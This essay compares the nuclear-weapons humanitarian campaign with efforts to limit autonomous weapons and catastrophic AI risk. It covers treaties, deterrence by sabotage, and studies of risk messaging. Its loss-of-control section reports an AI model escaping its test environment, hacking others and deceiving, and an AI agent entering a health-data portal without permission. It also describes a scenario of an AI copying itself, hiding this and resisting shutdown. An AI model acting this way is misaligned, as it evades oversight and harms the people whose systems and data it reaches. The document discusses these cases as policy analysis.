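Austria tried to get around the deadlock in the Geneva talks without abandoning them. In 2023 it sponsored the first General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons. It then held a conference in Vienna on 29 and 30 April 2024, led by Alexander Kmentt, the diplomat who had run the Vienna conference on nuclear weapons ten years earlier. More than 140 states took part. Austria's foreign minister, Alexander Schallenberg, said this was his generation's Oppenheimer moment, referring to the physicist who led the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. As in 2014, Austria published its own summary, which supported work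 on a binding treaty.

The General Assembly's disarmament committee has voted on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. The table's figures come from the United Nations for 2023, Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* for 2024, and its *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* for 2025.

| Committee vote | For | Against | Abstained |
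|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 |

In October 2026, 163 states voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons in the UN General Assembly's First Committee, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. Ten years earlier, 123 states had voted in the same committee to negotiate a ban on nuclear weapons.

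The comparison makes the newer campaign look more successful than it was, because the resolutions on autonomous weapons called for much less. In 2023 the committee asked the secretary-general to collect governments' views and write a report. The United States voted in favor, though it opposed a treaty. Russia and India voted no, and China abstained. In 2024 the committee added talks in New York, which gave countries outside the CCW a chance to take part.

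A better measure of support for a treaty is Stop Killer Robots' count of states that back a binding agreement or are open to negotiating one. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that count as 98, about half the members of the UN, though some of the 98 have said only that they are open to negotiating.

### The review conference of November 2026

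The Geneva talks made some progress in 2026. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that 128 countries agreed in early September on a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons. The ICRC's *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* (2026) had described the coming review conference as a chance to open treaty negotiations.

Seven countries proposed such negotiations: Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. According to Human Rights Watch, Austria, Ireland and Mexico had also belonged to the core groups behind the landmine, cluster munition and nuclear treaties. A small group of diplomats has thus used the same approach for thirty years. Belgium's participation is more telling because it is a NATO member and has stayed out of the TPNW. Unlike the TPNW, a treaty on autonomous weapons would not require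 it to renounce an ally's nuclear protection.

The conference opened on 16 November. Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, told Deen that Russia blocked the opening session in a dispute over the European Union's right to speak, and that the members never formally adopted an agenda. They met informally all week. After talks through the final night, they gave their experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". That phrase omits the word "negotiate", and Rauf says Russia insisted on removing "prohibitions and restrictions". The members will decide after the drafting whether the instrument will be binding.

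Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called this a "significant step forward". In 2021 the experts were working on "possible measures", so the promise of "an instrument" is an advance, but a small one for five years of work. Beatrice Fihn, who led ICAN and now runs the advocacy group Lex International, described it to the Associated Press as "pushing the can down the road for two more years". Her description is more accurate, because any member can still block the instrument in 2028. Russia says existing law is enough, and the United States prefers voluntary rules.

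The seven countries accepted the compromise, although supporters of a treaty could have walked out. On the last day of another failed CCW conference, in 2006, Norway announced separate talks that led to the cluster munition ban. Rauf thinks the most committed governments are increasingly willing to negotiate elsewhere if the next two years bring no progress.

### Statements on advanced AI

Max Tegmark, a machine-learning researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, criticised the outcome in Geneva, complaining that governments were content to talk "for the 14th year". He founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on autonomous weapons and on catastrophic AI risk, the danger that misuse or loss of control of advanced AI could kill very large numbers of people.

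The best-known statement on that danger is a single sentence, published in May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco. It calls for treating "the risk of extinction from AI" as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Nuclear campaigners never had comparable support from the people in charge of the weapons. But the statement was easy to sign because it does not call for any specific action. For much the same reason, the nuclear-weapon states could accept the phrase "catastrophic humanitarian consequences" in 2010.

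In September 2025 the journalist and Nobel Peace laureate Maria Ressa presented the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the UN General Assembly. More than 200 prominent people had signed the call, which urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that AI must not cross, with strong enforcement. The harms it named included engineered pandemics, disinformation, the manipulation of children, mass unemployment, human rights violations and the loss of human control. It left governments to decide the limits. By early December 2026 governments had not reached an agreement.

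The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* followed in October 2025. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, AI that would far exceed human abilities in nearly all intellectual tasks, until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. The harms it lists range from people becoming economically obsolete and losing their freedom and dignity to human extinction. Hinton and Bengio signed again, but the heads of the leading AI companies did not.

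The 2025 statement on superintelligence calls for a conditional prohibition. It leaves open that superintelligence might one day be safe, and it begins by praising what AI could do for health and prosperity. The TPNW's members, by contrast, promise "never under any circumstances" to have nuclear weapons, because they believe there is no safe way to possess them.

The list of harms can help win political support, because someone who doubts that AI will cause human extinction may still worry about jobs or children. The signatories ranged from Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, to Prince Harry. But the list gives readers no single event to imagine, whereas ICAN could ask what happens when a nuclear bomb explodes over a city. None of these texts names a person who has already been harmed.

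In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress. The bill would forbid superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits, halt the development of advanced AI, and set up a federal department for AI. Its title names a technology rather than a harm. The magazine Reason objected in a November headline that the bill would criminalise the AI that people already use. Casar has since prioritised a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

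The bill has not become law. If it did, it would bind several of the companies closest to building superintelligence, but not developers in China. By contrast, the TPNW began with countries that had no nuclear weapons.

### Draft treaties and their nuclear models

A 2023 draft called the Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous Artificial Intelligence copies the TPNW's title but replaces "Nuclear Weapons" with a term that is harder to apply. Governments know what a nuclear weapon is well enough to ban it without a definition, as the TPNW does. "Dangerous" AI runs on the same chips as harmless AI, and even developers may not know what a system can do until they have trained and tested it.

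Drafters usually deal with this by limiting the computing power developers may use to train a system. In 2023, Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed a treaty whose main provision was a worldwide limit of this kind. Computing power is only a rough guide to danger. As methods improve, developers can build an equally capable system with less computing power, so governments would have to keep lowering the limit.

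The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that has warned about superintelligence for two decades. In November 2025 its researchers published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which cites the NPT as a precedent. The agreement would ban training any system with more than 10^24 calculations, roughly a twentieth of the estimated number OpenAI used to train GPT-4, released in 2023. Governments would register advanced chips and monitor how their owners use them.

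| | NPT | TPNW | 2025 draft agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Led by | The United States and the Soviet Union | States without nuclear weapons | The United States and China |
| Forbids | Acquiring nuclear weapons, for all but five members | Having, using or threatening to use them, for every member | Training AI above a limit, and research towards superintelligence |
| Main check | Inspections of nuclear material | The same inspections, plus an unnamed authority for states that disarm | Tracking of AI chips and their use |

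The 2025 draft relies on the leading powers and on inspection, as the NPT does. But it would not give a few countries a permanent right to superintelligence, an important similarity to the TPNW. Those terms are easier to offer while no country has superintelligence. The United States and China would still keep their existing lead in ordinary AI, which other governments might resent.

The researchers admit that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist. The TPNW's negotiators had the same problem with the nuclear-armed states and went ahead without them. Doing so would be less useful for AI, because a treaty without the United States and China would leave out most of the companies and chips it needs to control.

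### What researchers take from nuclear history

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI. Hatz works at Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Center for Nuclear Disarmament, and sorted the works into four groups:

- **The first years of nuclear technology.** Researchers study how scientists and governments tried to control the bomb in the 1930s and 1940s.
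- **Security strategy.** They adapt ideas such as deterrence, arms races and controls on essential materials.
- **International institutions.** Many discuss an AI equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency.
- **Domestic safety.** They look at how governments regulate nuclear power stations, assign liability and investigate accidents.

Hatz never mentions the TPNW when discussing the 43 works. Some of them may refer to it in passing, but a review of this kind would probably have reported any major lesson they drew from the treaty.

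Hatz's method may also have kept such work out of the review. The example search terms include "arms control" and "nonproliferation", but not "disarmament" or "prohibition". Hatz also excluded studies that argue for extending existing law to AI-enabled weapons, and writers on autonomous weapons have used the TPNW as a model more often than other writers have. The review is therefore good evidence about research on AI governance in general, but not about the campaign against autonomous weapons.

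This literature comes closest to discussing abolition when it covers the early attempts to control nuclear weapons. In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have owned or controlled all dangerous nuclear activities. Zaidi and Dafoe, in one of the works Hatz reviews, find that for a few years after the war governments seriously considered ideas that would normally have seemed naive. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. They warn that rivals would see an AI agreement the same way if it locked in one country's lead. They think the NPT became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the bomb from spreading.

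Inspection is the other main theme. Many of the works compare advanced chips to enriched uranium, because AI developers need many chips and few companies can make them. But chips are harder to detect because they are not radioactive, and anyone who steals a trained model can copy it without the hardware that produced it. Baker is more hopeful and argues that inspectors could reduce the problem to one like those they have already solved for nuclear weapons, if governments develop the methods in time.

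Several authors contrast today's disagreement about AI with what Hatz summarises as the "unified response" to the bombing of Hiroshima. This contrast understates how hard it was to limit nuclear weapons. Occupation censors restricted what the Japanese press could print about the bomb, the Baruch Plan failed, and the Soviet Union tested its own weapon in 1949.

Hatz argues that the analogy can be useful even where the technologies differ, because it gives researchers concepts, shows them what has failed, and makes radical proposals easier to discuss. The same argument would support drawing lessons from the TPNW. However, most of the reviewed authors write about what leading powers and regulators should do, whereas the humanitarian initiative started from what other countries could do when the leading powers would not act.

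### Deterrence applied to AI

Deterrence has attracted more attention in AI policy than any other nuclear idea. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang adapt mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which either superpower could destroy the other even after being attacked. They call their version Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one country tried to dominate the others by building superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project, first with spying and cyberattacks and, as a last resort, by bombing data centres. The threat of sabotage would deter each government from trying.

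Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, which published the extinction statement, so he clearly takes the harm seriously. *Superintelligence Strategy*, which he co-wrote, gives that harm as the reason for the threats it proposes, much as supporters of nuclear deterrence give the destruction of Hiroshima as the reason for theirs. As Hatz notes, the paper also recommends keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and other rogue actors and strengthening American competitiveness.

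Nuclear deterrence relies on punishing a country after it attacks, while deterrence by sabotage relies on stopping it from getting what it wants. Suppose a government values superintelligence at G, the project costs K, and rivals have a probability q of noticing and disabling the project in time. The expected gain is (1 − q) × G, and the project is not worth starting if that is less than K. If the government values superintelligence at 100 times what the project costs, sabotage deters it only if q is above 99 per cent. The danger that sabotage might lead to war would give the government another reason not to start, so a lower q would be enough, but only if the government believed its rivals would take that risk.

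Rivals would also have to know when to act. A decisive advance in AI might be a new method that runs in an ordinary-looking data centre, which would be much harder to recognise than a nuclear attack. A government that feared sabotage would have reason to hide its work or move it underground, which would make its rivals more suspicious. They might then bomb a project that was far from superintelligence. The delegates in Nayarit had worried about the same kind of mistake in 2014, when they discussed false alarms from nuclear warning systems.

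## Whether a humanitarian reframing could work for catastrophic AI risk

Nuclear campaigners could point to two destroyed cities, survivors who remembered the bombings, and doctors who had measured the damage. Advanced AI has caused nothing comparable. But AI campaigners have an advantage that ICAN lacked, because a few countries outside the race to build the most capable systems make equipment needed to build them.

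### How the parts compare

| Part of the argument | Nuclear weapons | Catastrophic AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors | Hibakusha and people near test sites | None of a catastrophe, though existing AI has harmed people |
| Physical effects | Doctors and physicists agree on heat, blast and radiation | Well known for disease, disputed for loss of control |
| Object to ban | A warhead | A level of capability, usually estimated from computing power |
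| Neutral body | The Red Cross, which had worked in Hiroshima | The World Health Organization for disease, nobody yet for loss of control |
| States at risk without a say | More than 180, with little leverage over warheads | Nearly all, a few of which make essential equipment |
| Claimed benefit | Peace through deterrence | Growth, medicine and military advantage |

The part of the humanitarian argument that applies best to AI is that most countries are exposed to risks that others create. Mexico could object to other countries' conflicts threatening its food supply, and it could object on the same grounds to a few companies in the United States and China exposing it to the risks of AI without its consent.

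A neutral body like the Red Cross is harder to find for AI. The Red Cross had treated victims of nuclear weapons and assessed whether it could treat more. Scientific panels and outside evaluators can judge the evidence on AI, but they don't treat victims, and they often depend on the developers for access to the systems they study.

Nuclear weapons and AI also differ in their claimed benefits. Nuclear weapons are supposed to deter attacks, so campaigners could ask what would happen when deterrence failed. AI's defenders promise new medicines and faster growth, and people already use AI for both. A ban on superintelligence would leave existing systems alone, but opponents could still point to people it would harm, such as patients who die waiting for a drug that a more capable system might have found. Finke (2026) notes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that most proposals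 for such restrictions include plans to end them eventually because of these lost benefits. The TPNW has no such plan because its members see no benefit in nuclear weapons that would justify lifting the ban later.

The public may discount some of these promises. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), a summary of American focus groups, reports that participants did not believe many of the claims about health, food and the economy.

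### A pandemic engineered with AI help

Suppose a small group uses an AI system to help make a dangerous virus, then releases the virus in several cities. The 2013 Oslo conference found that nobody could respond adequately to a nuclear explosion, that experience had shown how devastating the effects were, and that those effects would cross borders.

The finding about borders is even stronger for a contagious disease than for a bomb. Covid-19 reached almost every country within months.

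People also have plenty of experience of the harm from pandemics. The influenza of 1918 killed tens of millions of people, and the World Health Organization estimates that Covid-19 caused about 15 million deaths in 2020 and 2021, including indirect ones. Deliberate attacks with pathogens have killed far fewer. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo sprayed anthrax in Tokyo in 1993 without killing anyone, and letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States in 2001. Anthrax hardly ever spreads from person to person, so neither attack could have started a pandemic.

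No known attack has depended on help from AI. The evidence that AI could provide such help comes from tests and from developers' precautions. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about laboratory problems published in 2025, an OpenAI model outscored 94 per cent of the expert virologists who took it, and models have improved since. In the same year, Anthropic and OpenAI added safeguards to their strongest models because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon. Answering questions about laboratory work is not the same as doing it, but governments can examine this evidence and run further tests.

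Oslo's finding about the response applies less well to pandemics. Hospitals ran short of beds and staff when COVID-19 spread in 2020, but scientists published the virus's genome in January, regulators in several countries had authorised vaccines by December, and vaccination later saved millions of lives. An engineered virus might spread too fast for this to work. Governments can still store masks, monitor sewage for new viruses and keep vaccine factories ready, and these measures help whether a virus comes from an animal or a laboratory. If governments could not help the victims of a pandemic, that would therefore be partly a choice, so they have a reason to prepare for pandemics as well as to prevent them.

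A humanitarian campaign about pandemics would also have a different target. A treaty in force since 1975 already bans biological weapons, so there is no legal gap like the one Austria promised to fill. But the treaty lacks inspections, and many countries do not require companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA. A conference on engineered pandemics could press for inspections and mandatory screening, and for limits on what AI systems will explain, without deciding whether anyone should build superintelligence.

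### Loss of control over AI

In the second case, a company gives an AI system a long research task, and the system copies itself to outside computers, hides the copying and resists attempts to shut it down. Nobody has died in such an event, and there is no historical record, as there is for disease, from which to estimate how many people would die.

AI systems have done some of these things on a small scale. Engagious describes the Hugging Face incident, named after a company that hosts AI models, in which an OpenAI model escaped its closed test environment, hacked others and engaged in deception. The incident came fully to light in the summer of 2026. Such incidents are more like the false alarms discussed in Nayarit than like Hiroshima, because they show that something can go wrong but not how much worse it could get.

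Harm from AI can cross borders, as the Oslo conference found the effects of a nuclear detonation would. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian data portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance, and the government did not learn of it until September, as Information Age reported in November. Australia had no say over how the American company had trained or tested the agent.

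Whether anyone could respond depends on how capable the system is. Engineers can isolate a weak one. Nobody could stop a superintelligence that resisted, but that is largely true by definition, whereas the Red Cross reached its conclusion about nuclear weapons by looking at what relief agencies could do. Investigation would be most useful for the cases in between. If a capable system had spread to data centres in three countries, governments would need to know who had the legal power to disconnect them, how long that would take, and which hospitals and banks would stop working. They could study these questions without agreeing on how likely the event is, just as delegates in Oslo discussed hospital beds without agreeing on deterrence.

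Carpenter (2026) suggests a similar exercise in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*. The US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and Carpenter wants it to do the same for the most severe AI risks. Insurers could base the price of a pandemic partly on past epidemics, but for loss of control they would have to assume a sequence of events that experts dispute, and the price would be no more reliable than that scenario.

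For loss of control to kill on a very large scale, developers must build an AI system far more capable than people, the system must pursue aims that nobody intended, people must fail to correct it in time, and it must obtain the means to kill. If someone gives each step a 90 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all four is about 66 per cent. At 50 per cent for each step, it is about 6 per cent. People who differ moderately about each step can therefore disagree widely about the overall risk. People could know that an atomic bomb would burn a city without settling a series of questions like this.

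### Who could testify

In September 2025 parents told a US Senate subcommittee about children who had died by suicide or been seriously harmed after using chatbots. Matthew Raine spoke about his son Adam, who died at 16, and Megan Garcia about her son Sewell Setzer, who died at 14. Both families had sued the companies that made the chatbots.

Like the hibakusha, these parents are witnesses who know at first hand what they lost, and a senator can hardly dismiss them for lacking technical expertise. But Setsuko Thurlow had lived through a small example of the nuclear war she wanted to prevent, and the parents had no such experience of a pandemic or of an AI system escaping human control.

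Their testimony supports the narrower claim that companies released products without making them safe enough for vulnerable users. This bears on catastrophic risk because some of the same companies are building much more powerful systems and asking the public to trust them. But a senator could believe all of the testimony and conclude only that chatbots need age checks and better responses to users in distress.

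California enacted separate laws on chatbot harms and catastrophic AI risk in the autumn of 2025. One required operators of companion chatbots to have procedures for users who express suicidal thoughts, and the other required the largest AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. Concern about children did not prevent the state from acting on catastrophic risk, but the chatbot law did not address that risk.

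The parents can describe a terrible harm, but its connection to catastrophe is loose. The Medicare breach is closer to loss of control, since an AI agent went where it had no permission to go. Its victims would still make weak witnesses, because they have little harm to describe. Australia's prime minister called the incident completely unacceptable but its direct effects minor, and people whose information was in the portal may have noticed nothing.

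Campaigners also need to respect what witnesses want. Nihon Hidankyo's members chose to campaign for the abolition of nuclear weapons. A parent who asks for safer chatbots has not asked for a ban on superintelligence, and a campaign that used the parent's grief to promote one without their consent would deserve criticism.

### Experiments on messages about AI risk

Some critics say warnings about extinction distract people from harms AI already causes. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this claim in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five headlines about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, and a control group read none. The existential-risk headlines raised ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on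 a five-point scale.

The extinction headlines had no consistent effect on worries about present harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. Participants considered these harms more likely than a catastrophe, even after reading about extinction. In one experiment the headlines led participants to rate present harms 0.42 points less serious on a ten-point scale, but a larger experiment did not reproduce the effect. Extinction warnings therefore do not seem to reduce concern about present harms, at least shortly after people read them. These results do not rule out the opposite risk, that a campaign that leads with grieving parents could draw concern away from catastrophe and towards present harms.

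Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, recommend taking that chance. They tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Participants saw four messages at a time and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk came last. Trippenbach and colleagues want the public to demand protection against AI's gravest risks, and they argue that everyday worries can create this demand. They also report that searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until stories about suicides linked to AI appeared in August 2025.

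The researchers' method ranks messages against one another, so a message in last place may still have some effect. Choosing a message in a survey is also much easier than contacting a politician. In their focus groups, people worried about their jobs but seldom connected this with politics, and often thought retraining was their own responsibility. The searches don't show what people wanted governments to regulate.

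Engagious tested a script that moved from present problems, such as jobs and harm to children, to catastrophic risks and then to proposed regulations. It used separate groups of conservative and liberal men and women. In July 2026 the firm supported the part about catastrophe with warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For August the firm replaced the executives' warnings with the Hugging Face incident, and participants stopped dismissing the future dangers as implausible. Most had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified by it.

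Focus groups are small, and the firm also changed other parts of the script between rounds, so the results don't show how much of the improvement came from the incident. They are still useful because they separate two kinds of present harm. Harms to jobs and children were in the script from the start and did not make catastrophe plausible to conservatives, whereas an AI system that had actually escaped its test environment apparently did. Present harm seems to support a claim about catastrophe when it is a smaller case of the same danger, and is more likely to replace that claim when the two have only AI in common.

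Participants in the first round supported the proposed regulations whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so campaigners may be able to win requirements for testing and incident reporting without first persuading people that extinction is a risk. A ban on superintelligence is harder to justify in this way, because its main purpose is to prevent something those participants doubted.

Written warnings can also affect people's views of AI. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave 97 Americans articles about severe dangers from AI. Afterwards the readers viewed AI's effect on society more negatively and had less confidence in safety testing. The result for fear of losing control was inconclusive, which is discouraging for campaigners on superintelligence. The researchers compared these readers with their own earlier answers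 rather than with a control group, so taking the survey twice may explain part of the change.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a larger shift after a talk and two-sided discussion at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Among the 89 attendees who completed both surveys, the median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50 to 70 per cent. Of those who knew little about the subject, 60 per cent raised their estimates and none lowered them, while 20 per cent of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised them. The audience had chosen to attend a talk about extinction, so the results are weak evidence about the general public. They suggest that the case for extinction persuades newcomers more than people who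 know the counterarguments, much as unfamiliar objections swayed many people in the American experiment on the TPNW.

In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried to give people something like the experience of events they had not lived through. Participants spent a few minutes writing a story about their own lives with the help of an AI system. In one experiment they imagined a 14-month wait for a medical specialist after cuts to training grants, and in the other a cyberattack on satellites. Compared with people who read an expert's story on the same subject, they rated the risk 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations closer to their own lives. Support for science funding rose by 0.16 standard deviations, and support for satellite security rose by 0.54.

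An attack on satellites is technical and unfamiliar, like most AI catastrophes, so the method might work for AI catastrophes too. But it could presumably make an exaggerated risk feel as immediate as a real one. Hibakusha moved people by describing things that had happened, and delegates could check their accounts against medical records. A campaign that warned about AI's power over people would also look odd if it used AI to write stories about invented victims.

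### Nuclear war is hypothetical too

AI campaigners can reply that nobody has experienced a large nuclear war either. People's beliefs about one are extrapolated from the two much smaller bombs dropped on Japan, and predictions of nuclear famine come only from disputed models. *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, affected public opinion even though no such attack had happened.

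Trippenbach and colleagues discuss this film and reject the comparison. They point out that in 1983 millions of people remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War, and pictures of Hiroshima were familiar from school. Viewers could start from something real and imagine more of it. To imagine loss of control over AI, people have to get from a hacked computer to a system that nobody can stop, which is a different kind of step.

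This weakens the comparison but does not invalidate it. The Hugging Face incident gave some Americans a starting point within weeks, and further incidents may give them others. An engineered pandemic is much easier to imagine for anyone who remembers Covid-19.

The physicist Leo Szilárd was in a position more like that of today's AI campaigners, because he tried to prevent a nuclear catastrophe when the bomb existed only in theory. He urged other physicists to keep research on fission secret and alerted policymakers. A study by Katja Grace, which Hatz summarises, found that he achieved limited or ambiguous success at best. His warning to President Roosevelt in 1939, in a letter that Albert Einstein signed, helped persuade the United States to begin the research that led to the bomb. Warnings that AI could overpower every government on Earth may likewise convince some governments that they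 need it first.

### When warnings become clichés

Repetition can also weaken a warning. *The 'standardization of catastrophe'* (Considine, 2017) takes its title phrase from Norman Cousins, a journalist who covered the 1946 nuclear tests at Bikini and saw public alarm fade after the first explosions. Considine argues that politicians and campaigners since 1945 have called nuclear weapons "unthinkable" and then demanded new thinking about them. Austria's 2014 pledge made many of the same points as UN resolutions from 1959, 1961 and 1978: the danger is unprecedented, it threatens humanity's survival, and all states share responsibility. In Considine's view, these familiar phrases let listeners avoid thinking and help preserve the existing order.

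Fiction supplied much of the language for nuclear weapons before they existed. H. G. Wells wrote about "atomic bombs" three decades before Hiroshima, and even more fiction preceded AI. When Engagious described the Hugging Face incident to participants, they mentioned *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *The Terminator*. Such films may help people grasp the danger, but they also make it easier to dismiss as entertainment.

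Considine's criticism applies better to the 2023 one-sentence statement on extinction than to the Oslo conference, where delegates heard about practical matters that are far from unthinkable. But Considine is also wary of the practical approach. The anthropologist Joseph Masco has recommended turning from the apocalypse to the everyday effects of nuclear weapons on communities, and Considine answers that this avoids the problem instead of solving it. The same objection applies to campaigners who stop talking about extinction and talk about jobs instead. It is less convincing against detailed work on how a government would deal with a pandemic or a runaway AI system, because that work is still about the catastrophe.

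### What countries outside the race control

Members of the TPNW could shame the nuclear-armed states but could not cut off their supplies. Kazakhstan, a member, mines more uranium than any other country, but the largest nuclear powers already have more bomb material than they need. AI developers, by contrast, keep buying new chips because old ones soon become outdated.

In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, Miotti (2026), who runs the campaign group ControlAI, describes how few companies supply advanced AI chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced ones, using machines that only ASML in the Netherlands can build, and most of the leading designs come from the American company NVIDIA. Miotti adds that the largest data centres use as much power as small cities and are visible from space. The Federation of American Scientists followed the construction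 of one in the United Arab Emirates with freely available satellite images.

In principle, then, the Netherlands and Taiwan have more power over superintelligence than all the TPNW's members have over nuclear weapons. But both depend on American protection, and Taiwan is not a member of the United Nations. The Dutch government has kept ASML's most advanced machines out of China since 2019, with strong encouragement from Washington. Using the same power against American companies would defy the United States, at great cost to ASML, the Netherlands' most valuable company.

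The governments with this leverage are also different from the majority that could win a vote at the UN. Hatz discusses a proposal called "Chips for Peace", under which participating countries would regulate advanced AI at home, share its benefits widely and restrict supplies to countries that stayed out. Critics fear such clubs would deepen the division between advanced states and everyone else, a complaint long made about the NPT. A humanitarian coalition would need to include both groups. Poorer countries could supply votes and legitimacy, and might ask for a share of the benefits in return.

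AI developers are companies, so they are vulnerable to some commercial pressures that don't affect nuclear arsenals. They need investors, and many need foreign customers, so a large market such as the European Union can set conditions for selling there. This kind of pressure hurt the makers of cluster munitions, but it would be weaker against an AI company that kept its most dangerous system for internal research, or one whose own government became its main customer.

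The leverage may not last. Miotti warns that within a few years, more efficient methods and hardware could make superintelligence so cheap to build that it can't be monitored. Nuclear campaigners took seven years to get from Kellenberger's speech to a treaty, and AI campaigners may not have that long.

### A ban without the United States and China

A treaty on superintelligence that both countries rejected could still discourage developers from moving elsewhere and set a rule for others to adopt later, but it would not stop the work already under way. Supporters of a ban therefore usually expect the leading powers to join out of self-interest.

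Let B be what a government would gain from superintelligence that stayed under control, L what it would lose if control failed, and d the probability of failure. Going ahead is worthwhile if (1 − d) × B is larger than d × L. If L is nine times B, that is true only when d is below 10 per cent, so a government that puts the risk at 5 per cent goes ahead and one that puts it at 20 per cent stops. In a survey that Hoes and Gilardi cite, the median machine learning researcher gave a 5 per cent chance of an outcome such as human extinction. Someone who thinks extinction is more than 19 times as bad as the benefits are good would stop even at 5 per cent.

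In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares reject the 5 per cent picture. They think that building superintelligence with anything like current methods would be suicide, and that any government that understood this would want to join a ban and help enforce it. If their estimate of d is right, this conclusion follows easily. But a humanitarian conference could not establish that estimate by describing the consequences, just as the 2013 and 2014 conferences could not establish how likely deterrence was to fail.

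The calculation also leaves out rivals. A government that expects someone else to build superintelligence anyway would lose the benefit by holding back and might still suffer the catastrophe. Yudkowsky and Soares would deal with holdouts through monitoring and, if necessary, military force, and they cite the American strikes on Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025 as a precedent. The ban would then rest on the kind of threat the humanitarian initiative was trying to get away from. The precedent is also discouraging because Iran's anger over attacks on its facilities contributed to the failure of the NPT conference a year later.

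*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) describes signs that governments are taking the consequences of losing control of AI more seriously. Twenty-eight countries signed a declaration on catastrophic risks at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023, and by May 2024 eleven countries and the European Union had agreed to form a network of AI safety institutes. These are real changes, but the institutes study and test AI, and a leading power sacrifices far less by agreeing to study a danger than by giving up the technology.

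Even an agreement that included both powers would have to allow for rapid change. Finke considers what would happen if China and all NATO members had signed and another country suddenly acquired enough chips to catch up. The fastest construction of a leading data centre so far took about four months, so Finke recommends letting members withdraw at four months' notice, compared with the twelve months the TPNW requires. A short notice period might persuade cautious governments to join, but it would also let them leave quickly if a rival worried them.

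### Resilience as an alternative

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, would put less weight on controlling the technology. They consider AI transformative, but expect its effects to be limited more by how fast people and organisations change than by how fast the technology advances. They favour a broad range of defences and say the most neglected is resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* similarly argues for measures that do not require governments to restrict what companies release, though it acknowledges that governments have so far been reluctant to invest in resilience.

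The AI debate differs most clearly from the nuclear one on whether preparation can help. Nuclear campaigners argued that nobody could prepare an adequate response to a nuclear attack, and many doctors opposed civil defence plans in the 1980s because the plans made nuclear war look survivable. Preparing for an engineered pandemic would save many lives, and a campaign that dismissed such preparation for fear of weakening the case for a ban would be seriously mistaken. Stronger computer security would similarly limit what a misbehaving AI agent could do.

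Resilience offers less protection against a system that can outthink the people defending against it. Kapoor and colleagues doubt that superintelligence would overcome the ordinary obstacles to change, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares expect that it would. Evidence about burn beds or vaccines won't settle this disagreement. But governments can already find out whether they could shut down a data centre in an emergency or vaccinate their populations in three months instead of a year.
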